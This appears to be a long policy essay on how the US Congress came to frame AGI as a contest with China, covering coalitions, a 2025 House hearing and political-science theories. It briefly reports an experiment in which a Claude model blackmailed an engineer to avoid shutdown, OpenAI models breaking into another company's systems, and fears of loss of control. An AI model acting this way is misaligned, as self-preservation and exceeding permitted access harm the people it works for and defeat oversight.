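# Why Washington Came to Treat AGI as a Contest with China

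## The China-competition coalition and the arrival of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. For decades, mainly researchers and novelists discussed these ideas. Between 2023 and 2026, a coalition of Republicans and Democrats in the United States Congress that had spent years working to limit China's technological power took them up. Members of Congress then argued about most AI policy in terms of competition with China. It is hard to tell whether this would have happened under any leadership or depended on particular people and decisions, partly because the coalition already existed when the technology arrived.

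Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter in politics. Four senators who led a bipartisan working group on AI acknowledged in 2024 that there was no wide agreement on what AGI is or on the threshold for achieving it, according to Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). A year later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, told colleagues that AGI is AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention", which adds independent action to the usual test of ability. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A lawmaker who speaks of AGI may therefore mean a product already on sale or a machine that nobody has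 built. The US government has added to the confusion since September 2026 by using "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, which is unrelated to the term's older meaning.

### Two ways to describe the danger

The rivalry framing presents AI mainly as a contest that the United States must win against China. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, used it to open *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a 2025 hearing on AI held by the House Select Committee on the CCP. He said the country was "in a new Cold War" and that AI was at the center of it. The shared-threat framing presents advanced AI mainly as a danger to all countries, whoever builds it. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, used it at the same hearing when she asked whether a loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have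 to contend with.

Slowing down looks reckless if the danger is that China builds AGI first, but a faster American program may bring the harm closer if the danger is AGI itself. Many officials hold both views and often express them in the same speech.

Either framing can lead to what political scientists call securitization, the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that a political actor presents an issue as a mortal danger to something the audience values, and the audience, if persuaded, accepts steps it would otherwise resist. This can happen whether or not the danger is real.

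Researchers coded twenty-five American texts on AI from government, technical organizations and the press. In the government texts they found two kinds of language. Threat language names an adversary and calls for urgent action, while risk language describes diffuse future harms and leads to regulation and monitoring. Across all the texts, language about an adversary seldom went together with regulation. Passages about an "adversary" overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while passages about "risk" overlapped with "regulation" 66 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used mostly risk language. The technical organizations tended to treat humanity as what needed protection, which scholars call macrosecuritization. Because the researchers picked the texts themselves, the sample cannot establish how common each kind of language was in Washington.

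### How the coalition formed

Congress was worried about China before the coalition formed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), China posed a serious challenge by the mid-2010s through its military modernization, its protectionism and its acquisition of foreign technology (sometimes by illegal means), and Congress responded with bills and hearings, often working closely with the executive branch. AI was already part of this concern in the fall of 2016, six years before ChatGPT, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a hearing by warning against ceding AI leadership to China and Russia.

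Two documents published in 2017 turned scattered worry into a program. In July China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. This gave American officials a target date to quote, and Tokuda was still quoting it in 2025. In December the Trump administration published a National Security Strategy that described China as a rival seeking to displace the United States in Asia. It put competition between great powers at the center of American policy, which gave agencies a new purpose for their work. Mark Beall, who worked on AI at the Pentagon, later told Congress that in 2018 he had noticed a popular book on machine learning, *The Master Algorithm*, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a New Year's address and took it as a very clear sign of Beijing's intentions. A book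 on a shelf is weak evidence, but the story gives a fair idea of what people at the Pentagon were watching for.

The coalition is informal. It consists of members of Congress in both parties, officials, agencies such as the Commerce Department (which runs export controls, the rules that ban or require licenses for selling listed goods abroad), think tanks, and some firms. They share a premise about China but disagree a good deal about what follows from it. Their sharpest disagreement is over whether to deny China advanced AI chips or sell it somewhat weaker ones so that Chinese firms stay dependent on American suppliers.

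The coalition is much better at holding hearings and getting clauses into bills that have to pass anyway than at passing laws of its own. *All Bark and No Bite?*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted at least 576 bills with China-related content between January 2023 and August 2024, 249 of them with sponsors from both parties. Five became law, compared with twelve in the Congress of 2019 and 2020. In the same period, Congress put about 200 provisions on China into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2024, the yearly defense policy law to which it attaches much of its technology legislation. The Asia Group's *The 119th Congress and China* (2025) counted 50 China-focused hearings in 2023 and nearly 40 in 2024, and judged the interest "wide but not deep". The coalition's most important AI measure, the October 2022 controls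 on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, came from the executive branch.

### Two bodies built for China

Congress has several forums for China policy, and two of them matter most for AGI. The older is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in October 2000 through that year's defense authorization act. Its *Charter* directs it to monitor, investigate and report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. Each party's leader in the House and in the Senate chooses three of the twelve members, so neither party can dominate. Members must have expertise in national security and US-China relations. The commission holds hearings, may obtain information from the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies, and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations.

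The law's list of topics for that report runs from weapons proliferation to the safety of imported food and does not include AI. The commission can still take up AI as a matter of Chinese technology, military power or trade. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But its mandate gives it no obvious way to treat AGI as a problem that would exist without China.

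The newer body is a House select committee on America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the Select Committee on the CCP. The House created it on January 10, 2023, by 365 votes to 65, a majority that few contested questions drew in that Congress. Taiwan News reported that all the Republicans who voted and 146 Democrats were in favor. Speaker Kevin McCarthy told the House that one of the greatest worries about the future was falling behind "Communist China", according to Roll Call's *House finds bipartisan agreement on a China-focused committee* (2023).

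The House Select Committee on the CCP has modest formal powers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), it may investigate China's economic, technological and security progress, hold hearings and submit recommendations, but it cannot act on any bill. Its *Rules of the Select Committee* include one on subpoenas. The resolution capped the committee at sixteen members, with at most seven appointed after consultation with the minority leader. The House renewed it in 2025. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, was its first chair, and Moolenaar succeeded him in 2024. Krishnamoorthi was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, until Ro Khanna of California took over in 2026.

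The select committee cannot legislate, but it has other ways to influence policy. It held its first hearing in prime time, investigated individual companies, and in December 2023 issued a report with 150 recommendations for restricting economic ties with China. Its members also introduce bills in their own names, which go to committees that can pass them. Members use the select committee to agree on how to describe a problem and to circulate remedies, which suits an unfamiliar subject such as AGI rather well.

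### What the think tanks do

Few members of Congress have staff who can assess a chip or a language model. Think tanks fill the gap by supplying witnesses and helping to draft bills. Some of their staff also go to work in government, either on loan or permanently.

Hawkish institutes focus first on China or military strategy and treat AI as one more field of competition. In June 2026, the Hudson Institute hosted Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to present their bills on chip exports. Banks's bill would give American buyers first refusal on advanced AI chips before sellers could ship them to countries under arms embargoes. "When you're in a war," Banks said there, "you don't give your enemy your best weapons" (account republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). The America First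 Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, sent its director of AI to testify at the select committee's April 2026 hearing on Chinese theft of American AI. The written testimony (Mahmood, 2026) cited the committee's own 2025 report.

AI-focused institutes start from the technology. The best known is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), a CSET team leader who specializes in AI and cybersecurity, told the USCC that his group studies the finances, semiconductors and models that advanced AI requires, and that all of these are areas "of intense competition with China". He described his field in terms that suited the commission on China that had invited him.

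The movement of staff into government is harder to measure and more disputed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the chip controls, credits former CSET officials at the White House and the Commerce Department with driving the Biden administration's export controls and shaping the views of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. It also describes how the idea of "choke point" technologies, which a rival cannot easily do without, caught on with Sullivan, congressional critics of China and Washington think tanks. According to the essay, an early concern about the misuse of AI turned into a concern about China around 2021 and 2022. This is a critic's account, and its claims about who influenced whom need corroboration. Its claim that people moved from an AI-focused institute into the offices that wrote the controls is less contentious.

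Institutes that serve Congress can influence bills quite directly. The Law Reform Institute, for instance, brings opposing interests together to draft legislation. Its managing director, Joe Khawam, calls the race framing "incomplete", so these institutes do not all promote the same view.

### Three signs of absorption

Absorption occurs when an existing coalition takes up a new issue, handles it in its own committees and offices, and applies its own arguments and policy tools to it. The idea is useful only if an observer could find that absorption had not occurred, and three signs make it possible to test for this.

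One is venue, the committee, agency or court that decides an issue. AGI could go to a body focused on China, a science or commerce committee, or a new regulator. Another is tools. The coalition uses export controls, bans on Chinese products, investment screening and measures against theft. Mandatory safety tests, licenses for developers and liability for accidents come from outside the coalition. The last is argument, and a rough test is whether the case for a measure still holds when references to China are removed from a speech.

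The signs do not always appear together. Supporters of a safety bill may argue for it by citing competition with China, and someone may urge a China committee to support cooperation with Beijing. The signs also don't show why a coalition took up an issue. It might have done so because no other body was ready for the issue, because somebody steered it there, or because it belonged there.

### The hearing of June 25, 2025

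The select committee's hearing on AI is a good case to test them on, since members of both parties talked openly about AGI and about people losing control of it. The hearing lasted an hour and forty minutes. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank; Beall, by then at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

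The venue clearly belonged to the coalition, so members raised general questions about AI in a setting devoted to the Chinese Communist Party. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether failing to adopt a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, an entirely domestic matter, would hold America back in its competition with China.

Some of the proposed policies targeted China, while others addressed risks from AI itself. Moolenaar promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location and sellers to report diversion. He and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, a ban on federal use of Chinese and Russian models, that same day. Beall urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese customers from renting restricted chips through the cloud. All three bills are standard tools of China policy. But Beall also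 asked for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and for a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, before knowing it is safe, and promised an AGI Safety Act. Khanna raised mandatory outside verification. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI.

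The China measures already had names and legislative text, while the safety measures were mostly requests and intentions. Krishnamoorthi was still working on his bill, and Mahnken told Moulton that the world was "so far" from any such agreement. A coalition with years of practice can produce a chip bill quickly, but in June 2025 nobody in the room had a similar supply of draft bills for AGI.

Absorption shows most clearly in the arguments, though it was also least complete there. In two questions, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, moved from a finding about an American model to a worry about Chinese ones. He first asked whether he should be worried about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, playing an assistant at a fictional company, tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Clark said no, because American companies do such research and publish it, whereas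 nobody would hear of the same behavior in Chinese models, from which "severe risks could come". Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could lie dormant for six months before turning.

Something similar happened to safety research. Clark's written testimony, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), called winning the race "necessary but not sufficient", with safety as the missing part. Asked about AI systems that do AI research, he said that without work on the safety problems "you will lose the race". This may have been shrewd advocacy before that audience, but it made safety a means to victory, and a member who decided that safety slowed America down would have had a reason to drop it. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked Mahnken whether too much attention to safety could inhibit speed, Mahnken answered "Absolutely".

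Beall resisted the fusion more than the other two witnesses. In his written statement, Beall (2025) wrote, "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two." One is the familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage. The other is the race toward superintelligence, which he described to the committee as "humanity against time". When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what red line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross, Beall placed it at an AGI-level system that builds its own successors, a limit that applies to American developers as much as to Chinese ones. Tokuda's question about loss of control by any country, the clearest shared-threat argument that morning, came as her time ran out. She asked for written answers, and the chair moved to the next member.

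Transformer's newsletter that week, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, found the hearing "unsurprisingly focused" on beating China but with substantive attention to safety, more than would have been thinkable a few months earlier. That seems right. Loss of control stayed on the agenda even as it was absorbed into the debate about China, and the China committee arguably gave it fuller consideration than it was getting elsewhere in Congress. But most speakers had to connect it to China before they could do anything with it.

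One hearing is limited evidence, since a committee on the Chinese Communist Party will naturally focus on the party. The transcript shows how the coalition treats AGI once it takes up the subject, but not whether Congress as a whole treats it the same way.

### How often lawmakers pair AI with China

Few sources count how often members of Congress link AI to China. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) called the race with China the "dominant congressional concern" on AI, but this was the impression of one researcher, who had testified at three AI hearings. The closest to a count is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 blog post that used one language model to collect every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. A score of 0 meant that the member did not bring up China or thought it irrelevant, 50 that it was one motive among several,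 and 100 that it was the only one. Most members with a record on AI had China in mind when they spoke about it, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to treat it as the only motive. The search found no substantial quotes for 151 members.

The post also lists 21 members who take AGI seriously. Its notes describe seven of them as concerned only or mostly with losing a race to China. Six of those seven are among the ten Republicans listed, and one is among the eleven Democrats and independents. Most of the rest also raise safety. On this evidence, the members who take AGI seriously were less focused on the race with China than their colleagues, at least on the Democratic side. The author calls the scores noisy, and they measure what members say in public, which may differ from how they vote.

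By 2026 both parties routinely used the race to argue for opposite ends. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* collects examples. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, cited it to support a bill that would let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries, and Andy Barr, also of Kentucky, cited it to argue for burning more coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it against the Trump administration, which had allowed sales of some less advanced AI chips to China. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that the phrase had become commonplace and asked what strategy lay behind it. In the same article, Khawam says that the competition is real but that people use the story to "unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own merits.

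Senators also described AI as a race. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a resolution for American AI dominance with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and said that the country's prosperity and safety rest on "our ability to win the AI race" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). Banks said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026 that no contest mattered more for America's future (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument even to cooperation with Beijing. He said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

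The premise of a contest with China can support coal, chip bans, chip sales and a safety protocol, so it does not dictate policy, but it does determine which reasons count. Some lawmakers have made proposals that do not rest on it. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, Moran, who had asked about red lines for China a year before, joined the California Democrat Ted Lieu in proposing that the government be able to order the shutdown of rogue AI. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the bill. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Both proposals concern AI systems that escape control, including American ones.

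### Four explanations

There are four main accounts of why the rivalry framing nonetheless prevailed. More than one may be true, and if several causes were each sufficient, removing any one of them would not have changed the outcome.

On the institutional account, the committees, agencies and budgets already devoted to China would have drawn in any powerful new technology, whoever ran them. A second account attributes the outcome to a small group of officials and advisers who chose to link AI to China and could have chosen otherwise. A third is that AI companies persuaded Washington that it was in a race because this served their interests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) expresses this suspicion, calling the race story largely "a fiction" that helps to justify policies that favor the companies. The simplest explanation is that China is a capable rival with ambitions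 in AI, and Washington read the situation correctly.

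## Theories of how political systems absorb new issues

The four explanations rely, often implicitly, on several long-standing political science theories about how governments take up unfamiliar problems. These theories disagree about how much a new president, a new committee or a frightening accident can change the way a government understands a problem it is already working on.

### Officials and their offices

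Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to set out three models of how a government acts, most fully in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Model I treats the government as one rational person who weighs the options and picks the best. Model II treats it as a set of organizations following existing routines. Routines change slowly, so the best forecast of what an agency will do next year is what it did this year. An agency that meets an unfamiliar problem looks for answers close to its existing work. In Model III, the people who run these organizations bargain with each other, and the resulting policy is often one that none of them wanted. The model's best-known claim is that the positions officials take on an issue depend on the job they hold.

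For AGI, Model II predicts that the Commerce Department will look for something to license and that intelligence offices with China desks will assess China's progress. Model III predicts that officials whose budgets and standing depend on competition with China will favor the account of AGI that makes their offices matter.

Officials can also agree on a program while disagreeing about which country it targets. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of a book by former Pentagon official Morton Halperin and Priscilla Clapp, describes a case from 1967. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a missile defense against China, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the same system as a first step toward one against the Soviet Union. Halperin and Clapp argue that officials share some images of the world but want the government to do different things. The idea of AGI as a contest with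 China could be one of those shared images, vague enough to suit offices with quite different aims.

The main objection is that all this leaves out the president. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that the president chooses most of the important players and decides who gets to advise him, and that agencies make policy by themselves only where he isn't paying attention. He also argued that officials often don't take the positions their jobs would predict (in the Cuban missile crisis the defense secretary was less warlike than the generals) and that routines cannot explain sharp changes such as Nixon's visit to China. If he was right, a president who cared about AGI could change the framing within months, but would otherwise leave it to the agencies.

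In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) tested whether an adviser's office determines the policies the adviser favors, using automated and manual coding of 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War, many of them records of advice to presidents. State Department officials talked more than others about the adversary's politics and expressed more uncertainty, but they were as likely as Defense Department officials to recommend aggressive measures. An adviser's office predicted what the adviser knew but not which policies the adviser preferred. Presidents watch their advisers closely in a crisis, so the result may not apply to technology policy, which develops slowly over years. Still, it suggests that a political system could absorb a new issue without self-interest driving the process. For example, a committee that invites experts on China will learn about China's AI because that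 is what its witnesses know.

### What a coalition will not give up

Paul Sabatier moved the focus from offices to alliances that cut across them. His 1988 article, *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*, proposed studying policy over a decade or more, through the beliefs of everyone who regularly works on an issue. He developed the framework with Hank Jenkins-Smith. An advocacy coalition may include legislators, officials, researchers, lobbyists and journalists who share beliefs and coordinate their efforts. The framework sorts these beliefs into three layers.

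Deep core beliefs are basic values that apply to every subject, such as whether to put the nation or humanity first. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field and cover what the main problem is, who causes it and what kind of action the government should take. Secondary beliefs are about how to carry out a policy, such as the performance level at which a chip should need an export license.

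Only the secondary beliefs change easily, partly because people can process only so much information and use their beliefs to filter it (Weible and Nohrstedt 2012). They also tend to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which the framework calls the devil shift. Deeper beliefs are also harder to change for social reasons. An official who decides that a chip rule has failed can rewrite it without losing allies, but deciding that China was never the main problem would mean breaking with colleagues and disowning years of work, so officials need much stronger evidence to accept that conclusion.

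Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith inferred that the core of a government program will seldom change while the coalition behind it holds power. Significant change normally needs an outside shock, such as an economic crisis or a new governing majority, and even then someone has to exploit it. The China-competition coalition includes leading members of both parties, so an ordinary election would not provide the shock. Under this framework, the coalition's quarrel over chip sales to China is plausibly about a secondary belief, since both sides want to limit China's power. Safety could enter the coalition's program at this secondary level, as a means of winning. Jack Clark presented it that way to the select committee in 2025.

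An analyst can misuse the three layers by deciding, after a belief has changed, that it must have been secondary. The framework also works best on mature fields with settled camps. In 2023 few members of Congress had any beliefs about AGI to defend, so the framework's firm predictions are about the older coalition that took up the subject.

### Timing and ready-made proposals

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington, gives much more weight to timing. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, events and statistics draw attention to a condition, and people start to think the government should fix it. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, many of which go unused until a problem comes up that they might solve.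 The political stream includes elections, changes of administration and the public mood. Now and then the streams meet and a policy window opens. A policy entrepreneur, someone willing to put time and reputation into a proposal, then connects the problem, the proposal and the politics before the window closes.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put advanced AI in the problem stream. The export controls on chips were nearly two months old, so the policy stream already held a tool aimed at China. In January 2023 a new House majority took office and wanted to act on China. On Kingdon's account, this coincidence could explain a good deal of Washington's focus on China, and different proposals might have produced a different result. An accident would open another window for anyone with a bill ready. The break-in by OpenAI models in July 2026 was followed by a bill that would let the government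 order the shutdown of rogue AI, the sort of response Kingdon would expect.

The main weakness of Kingdon's theory is that it offers no reliable way to predict when a policy window will open or which policy entrepreneur will succeed, although a historian can nearly always identify both afterwards.

### Where an issue is decided, and how people picture it

American policy tends to stay the same for years and then change suddenly. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones attribute the stability to a policy monopoly, which depends on a policy image and a venue. The policy image is the set of ideas through which people understand an issue. A legislator who associates spending on the poor with children's chances in life, for example, sees it differently from one who associates it with handouts. The venue is where the issue is decided, and its rules determine who may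 take part. While both stay in place, pressure for change provokes resistance that cancels it, as a thermostat corrects a change in temperature.

Sudden change comes from the opposite process, in which each step makes the next one easier. Baumgartner and Jones give two reasons this happens in politics. People copy each other, as donors do when they back a candidate because other donors have. People can also pay attention to only a few sides of an issue at once, so a shift of attention can reverse their judgment even if their values stay the same. An early lead can last a long time, whatever caused it. Silicon Valley, for example, keeps its industry because skilled programmers already live there, although nobody can say with confidence why it started there.

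If AGI followed this pattern, lawmakers would have copied the first language that got a response, and small events in 2022 and 2023 could have had lasting effects. The result would also be less secure than it looked. In a 1991 passage quoted in *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner and Jones wrote that a change of venue can bring "dramatic reversals in policy outcomes". Moving AI policy to a committee with no responsibility for China might cause such a reversal.

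Baumgartner and Jones acknowledge that economists have challenged the idea of lock-in on both evidence and theory. Their theory covers both long stability and sudden change, so it can fit any history unless its users say beforehand which to expect. Its one testable claim is that the two processes do not operate on the same issue at the same time.

### Who can declare an emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how an issue leaves ordinary politics altogether. The book is the main source for the idea of securitization, and its approach is known as the Copenhagen School, after the research institute where it developed. In their terms, declaring a mortal threat is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts the claim.

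Anyone may make such a claim, but few succeed. Speakers are more likely to succeed if they have official authority or recognized expertise, if their claim includes a point of no return and a way out, and if the audience already associates the object with danger, as it does with tanks. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A president who wants export controls has to persuade a few senior officials, while a program that needs money needs congressional approval. An AI researcher who warns of human extinction may convince much of the public without persuading either audience.

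The approach also suggests why policymakers might have linked AGI to China. Buzan and his colleagues observed that when a threat persists, institutions form to deal with it, and people no longer have to argue that it is urgent. By 2023 Congress had accepted that China was such a threat. It was therefore easier to present AGI as part of that threat, which required the audience to accept only one new claim, than to argue from the beginning that AGI was dangerous in itself.

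Critics have long complained that the theory is vague about who the audience is and how anyone can tell that it has accepted a claim. If the only proof of acceptance is the exceptional measure that followed, the explanation is circular. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) makes a different criticism, that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but not what governments then did about it. The paper argues that agencies use their existing habits and procedures to turn an alarming claim into routine practice. It maps which terms occurred close together in official American documents on AI from 2023 to 2025. The best-connected terms included "risk", "right" and "privacy", and "safety" was most closely associated with robustness and reliability. The selection included President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used mostly risk language, so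 a different selection might give different results. But agencies were evidently writing rules about AI in a different vocabulary from the one members of Congress used in speeches.

### Where the predictions differ

The theories disagree about what would weaken the rivalry framing once it was in place.

| Theory | New president | New committee | Dramatic accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Little change, unless the president takes a personal interest | Change if it has its own staff and a stake in another view | Each office interprets it through its own duties |
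| Advocacy coalitions | Little change if the president belongs to the coalition | Little change if coalition members run it | Possible change, if a rival coalition exploits it |
| Kingdon's streams | An opening | Little change by itself | An opening for whoever has a proposal ready |
| Venues and images | Little change by itself | Large change if its members have no stake in China policy | Large change if attention moves to another side of AI |
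| Copenhagen School | Change if the president names another threat and the audience agrees | A new audience, which may accept other claims | Easier to claim a new threat, but someone must claim it |

The theories disagree most clearly about committees. The House select committee on China was new in 2023, but it is a poor test of whether venue matters because it was created to focus on China. A new committee on AI would be a better test. If its members still talked mainly about China, venue would matter less than Baumgartner and Jones think.

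Accidents in American laboratories help test these theories because China is hard to blame for them. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 Representative Neal Dunn turned a question about an American model into a worry about Chinese ones, which the beliefs of his coalition can explain. A year later, after the OpenAI break-in, Representative Nathaniel Moran backed a shutdown power that applies to American systems. A shift of attention can explain his response.

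### Theories that fit everything

All these theories explain the past better than they forecast. Krasner made this criticism of Allison in 1972. Allison had said that position reliably predicts an official's stand, but he also allowed that officials bring their own "baggage" and act from national, organizational, group and personal interests, which together cover almost any decision. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found it hard to establish what Models II and III assume, or even where one stops and the other starts, and judged Model III too complicated in some respects. Schub warns that if an office's interests depend on the context, scholars may infer them from the policies it supported, and then no evidence could count against the theory.

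These theories are easier to test if we decide beforehand what evidence would count against them. It would count against bureaucratic politics if officials kept arguing for the race after moving to offices that gain nothing from it. It would count against the advocacy coalition framework if many members of the China-competition coalition dropped their premise about China without any outside shock. Exceptional measures that nobody justified to any audience would be hard to explain with the Copenhagen School's theory. Kingdon's account is the hardest to disprove, and it may be more useful as a checklist for historians than as a theory to test.

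### What overdetermination means

An outcome is overdetermined when at least two causes were present and each, in the circumstances, would have produced it without the others. The usual example in philosophy is a firing squad in which two bullets strike the prisoner together and either would have killed him, so neither was necessary. In a slightly different case, one marksman holds fire because a colleague has already hit the prisoner. Only the colleague's shot killed him, but stopping it would not have saved him, because the other marksman would have fired. Similarly, it may be that companies persuaded Washington to see AGI as a race, but that China committees would have reached the same view without them.

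An outcome can be very likely without being overdetermined. Suppose that four independent causes could each produce an outcome, and that each has a 60 percent chance of arising. The outcome then has a probability of about 97 percent (1 − 0.4⁴), and ruling out one cause lowers it only to about 94 percent (1 − 0.4³). If the outcome instead has only one possible cause, with a 97 percent chance of arising, it is just as likely, but ruling out that cause prevents it. Showing that the rivalry framing was very likely therefore does not show that it would have survived the loss of any particular cause.

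The causes of the rivalry framing are unlikely to be independent. If China's growing power led Congress to create the committees, and the committees then took up AGI, then without that growth in power the committees would not have been there to do so. Timing also matters, because without Chinese ambitions in 2010 there might have been no committees in 2023, but by 2023 the committees could probably have continued for some time even if the threat had faded.

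### How to test a history that did not happen

James Fearon argued in a 1991 article that any claim about the cause of a single event implies a counterfactual. Saying that an official caused a policy, for example, implies that the policy would have been different without that official. Fearon wanted scholars to state and defend the counterfactual, or to compare real cases. He also required that the imagined change be compatible with everything else the argument assumes, a condition philosophers call cotenability. A scholar who imagines history without China's AI industry, for instance, cannot assume that Washington would still have feared it.

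Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out a fuller set of standards in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They asked scholars to state exactly what a counterfactual changes and what follows from it, and to connect the two by principles that fit established theory and statistics. A good counterfactual should also have implications that scholars can check against other evidence. Under their minimal-rewrite rule, scholars alter as little of the known history as possible, because each further change makes it harder to tell which one made the difference.

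The rule that a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible is easier to apply to some questions about AGI than to others. Imagining a different national security adviser in 2021 is a fair test because it requires changing only one appointment. Imagining Congress without the House select committee requires much more. About 150 members would have had to switch sides to defeat the vote that created it, and a Congress in which that happened would have differed in many other ways. When no small change is enough, researchers can compare real cases instead, such as London, which faced the same technology in 2023, or Washington in the 1980s, when Japan was its technological rival.

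Counterfactuals are most useful for moments when several results were possible. In a 2007 article, Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined a critical juncture as a period, short compared with how long its effects last, in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. A juncture can end without change if people had a real choice and kept what they had. A period is also a juncture only for something in particular, since a year that decided one agency's future may not have affected another agency.

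Dramatic events alone are therefore poor evidence of a critical juncture. If every plausible decision in 2023 would have led Washington to frame AGI as a rivalry with China, the eventful months after ChatGPT's release were not a critical juncture for that framing. To show that they were, a historian would have to find an alternative that people with power seriously considered, and a small change that could have made them adopt it.

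### Three outcomes to explain

"Washington came to see AGI as a race with China" covers three developments that may have had different causes.

Washington began to describe AI as a rivalry with China well before it discussed AGI. Senator Ted Cruz was warning about Chinese leadership in AI in 2016, and the idea became official with China's AI plan and the American security strategy of 2017. What companies said about AGI after ChatGPT therefore cannot explain it, and any critical juncture must have come earlier. China's published ambitions are an obvious possible cause.

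The framing of AGI as a contest came later and faced more competition, because between 2023 and 2025 lawmakers also heard AGI described as a shared threat. The existing framing of AI made it easier to treat AGI as a race, but members could still have regarded ordinary AI as a contest and AGI as a common danger. Mark Beall asked them to do roughly that when he spoke of two races. The theories differ most here about how much individual people mattered.

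Specific policies don't follow automatically from either framing. The chip controls of October 2022 came before Congress paid much attention to AGI, so a congressional debate about AGI cannot have caused them. Many bills that used the language of rivalry never became law. Policies also differ in how many people must agree to them. A new export rule needs a handful of officials and a willing president, while a statute needs majorities in both chambers, so one determined official has a far better chance of deciding whether a rule exists and what it contains than of doing the same for a law.

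## The institutional explanation: Huawei and 5G as the model

By the time members of Congress began to discuss AGI, the federal government had spent a decade working out what to do about Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker it distrusted. The dispute was mainly about 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. In its strongest form, the institutional explanation is that the campaign against Huawei left behind laws, experienced staff and arguments, which officials applied to AI because they were available. On this view, nobody had to decide that AGI was a China problem, because the offices with the power to act quickly on a new technology already worked on China, and a different president or committee chair would have inherited the same offices.

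Writers on trade and industrial policy come closest to this view, though few apply it to AGI. Ryan and Burman (2024), in *The United States–China 'tech war'*, found that the Biden administration expanded its predecessor's approach to Huawei, which is the continuity between parties that the explanation predicts. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) connects restrictions on single firms to later controls on the computing power behind frontier AI. Andrew Elrod, whose work Phenomenal World (2025) discusses, describes a "national security synthesis" in which rivalry with China justified expensive industrial policy after Biden's social program failed in Congress. Elrod's account leaves more room for political choice because it treats Biden's turn to rivalry as a response to that failure.

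### From a warning to a ban

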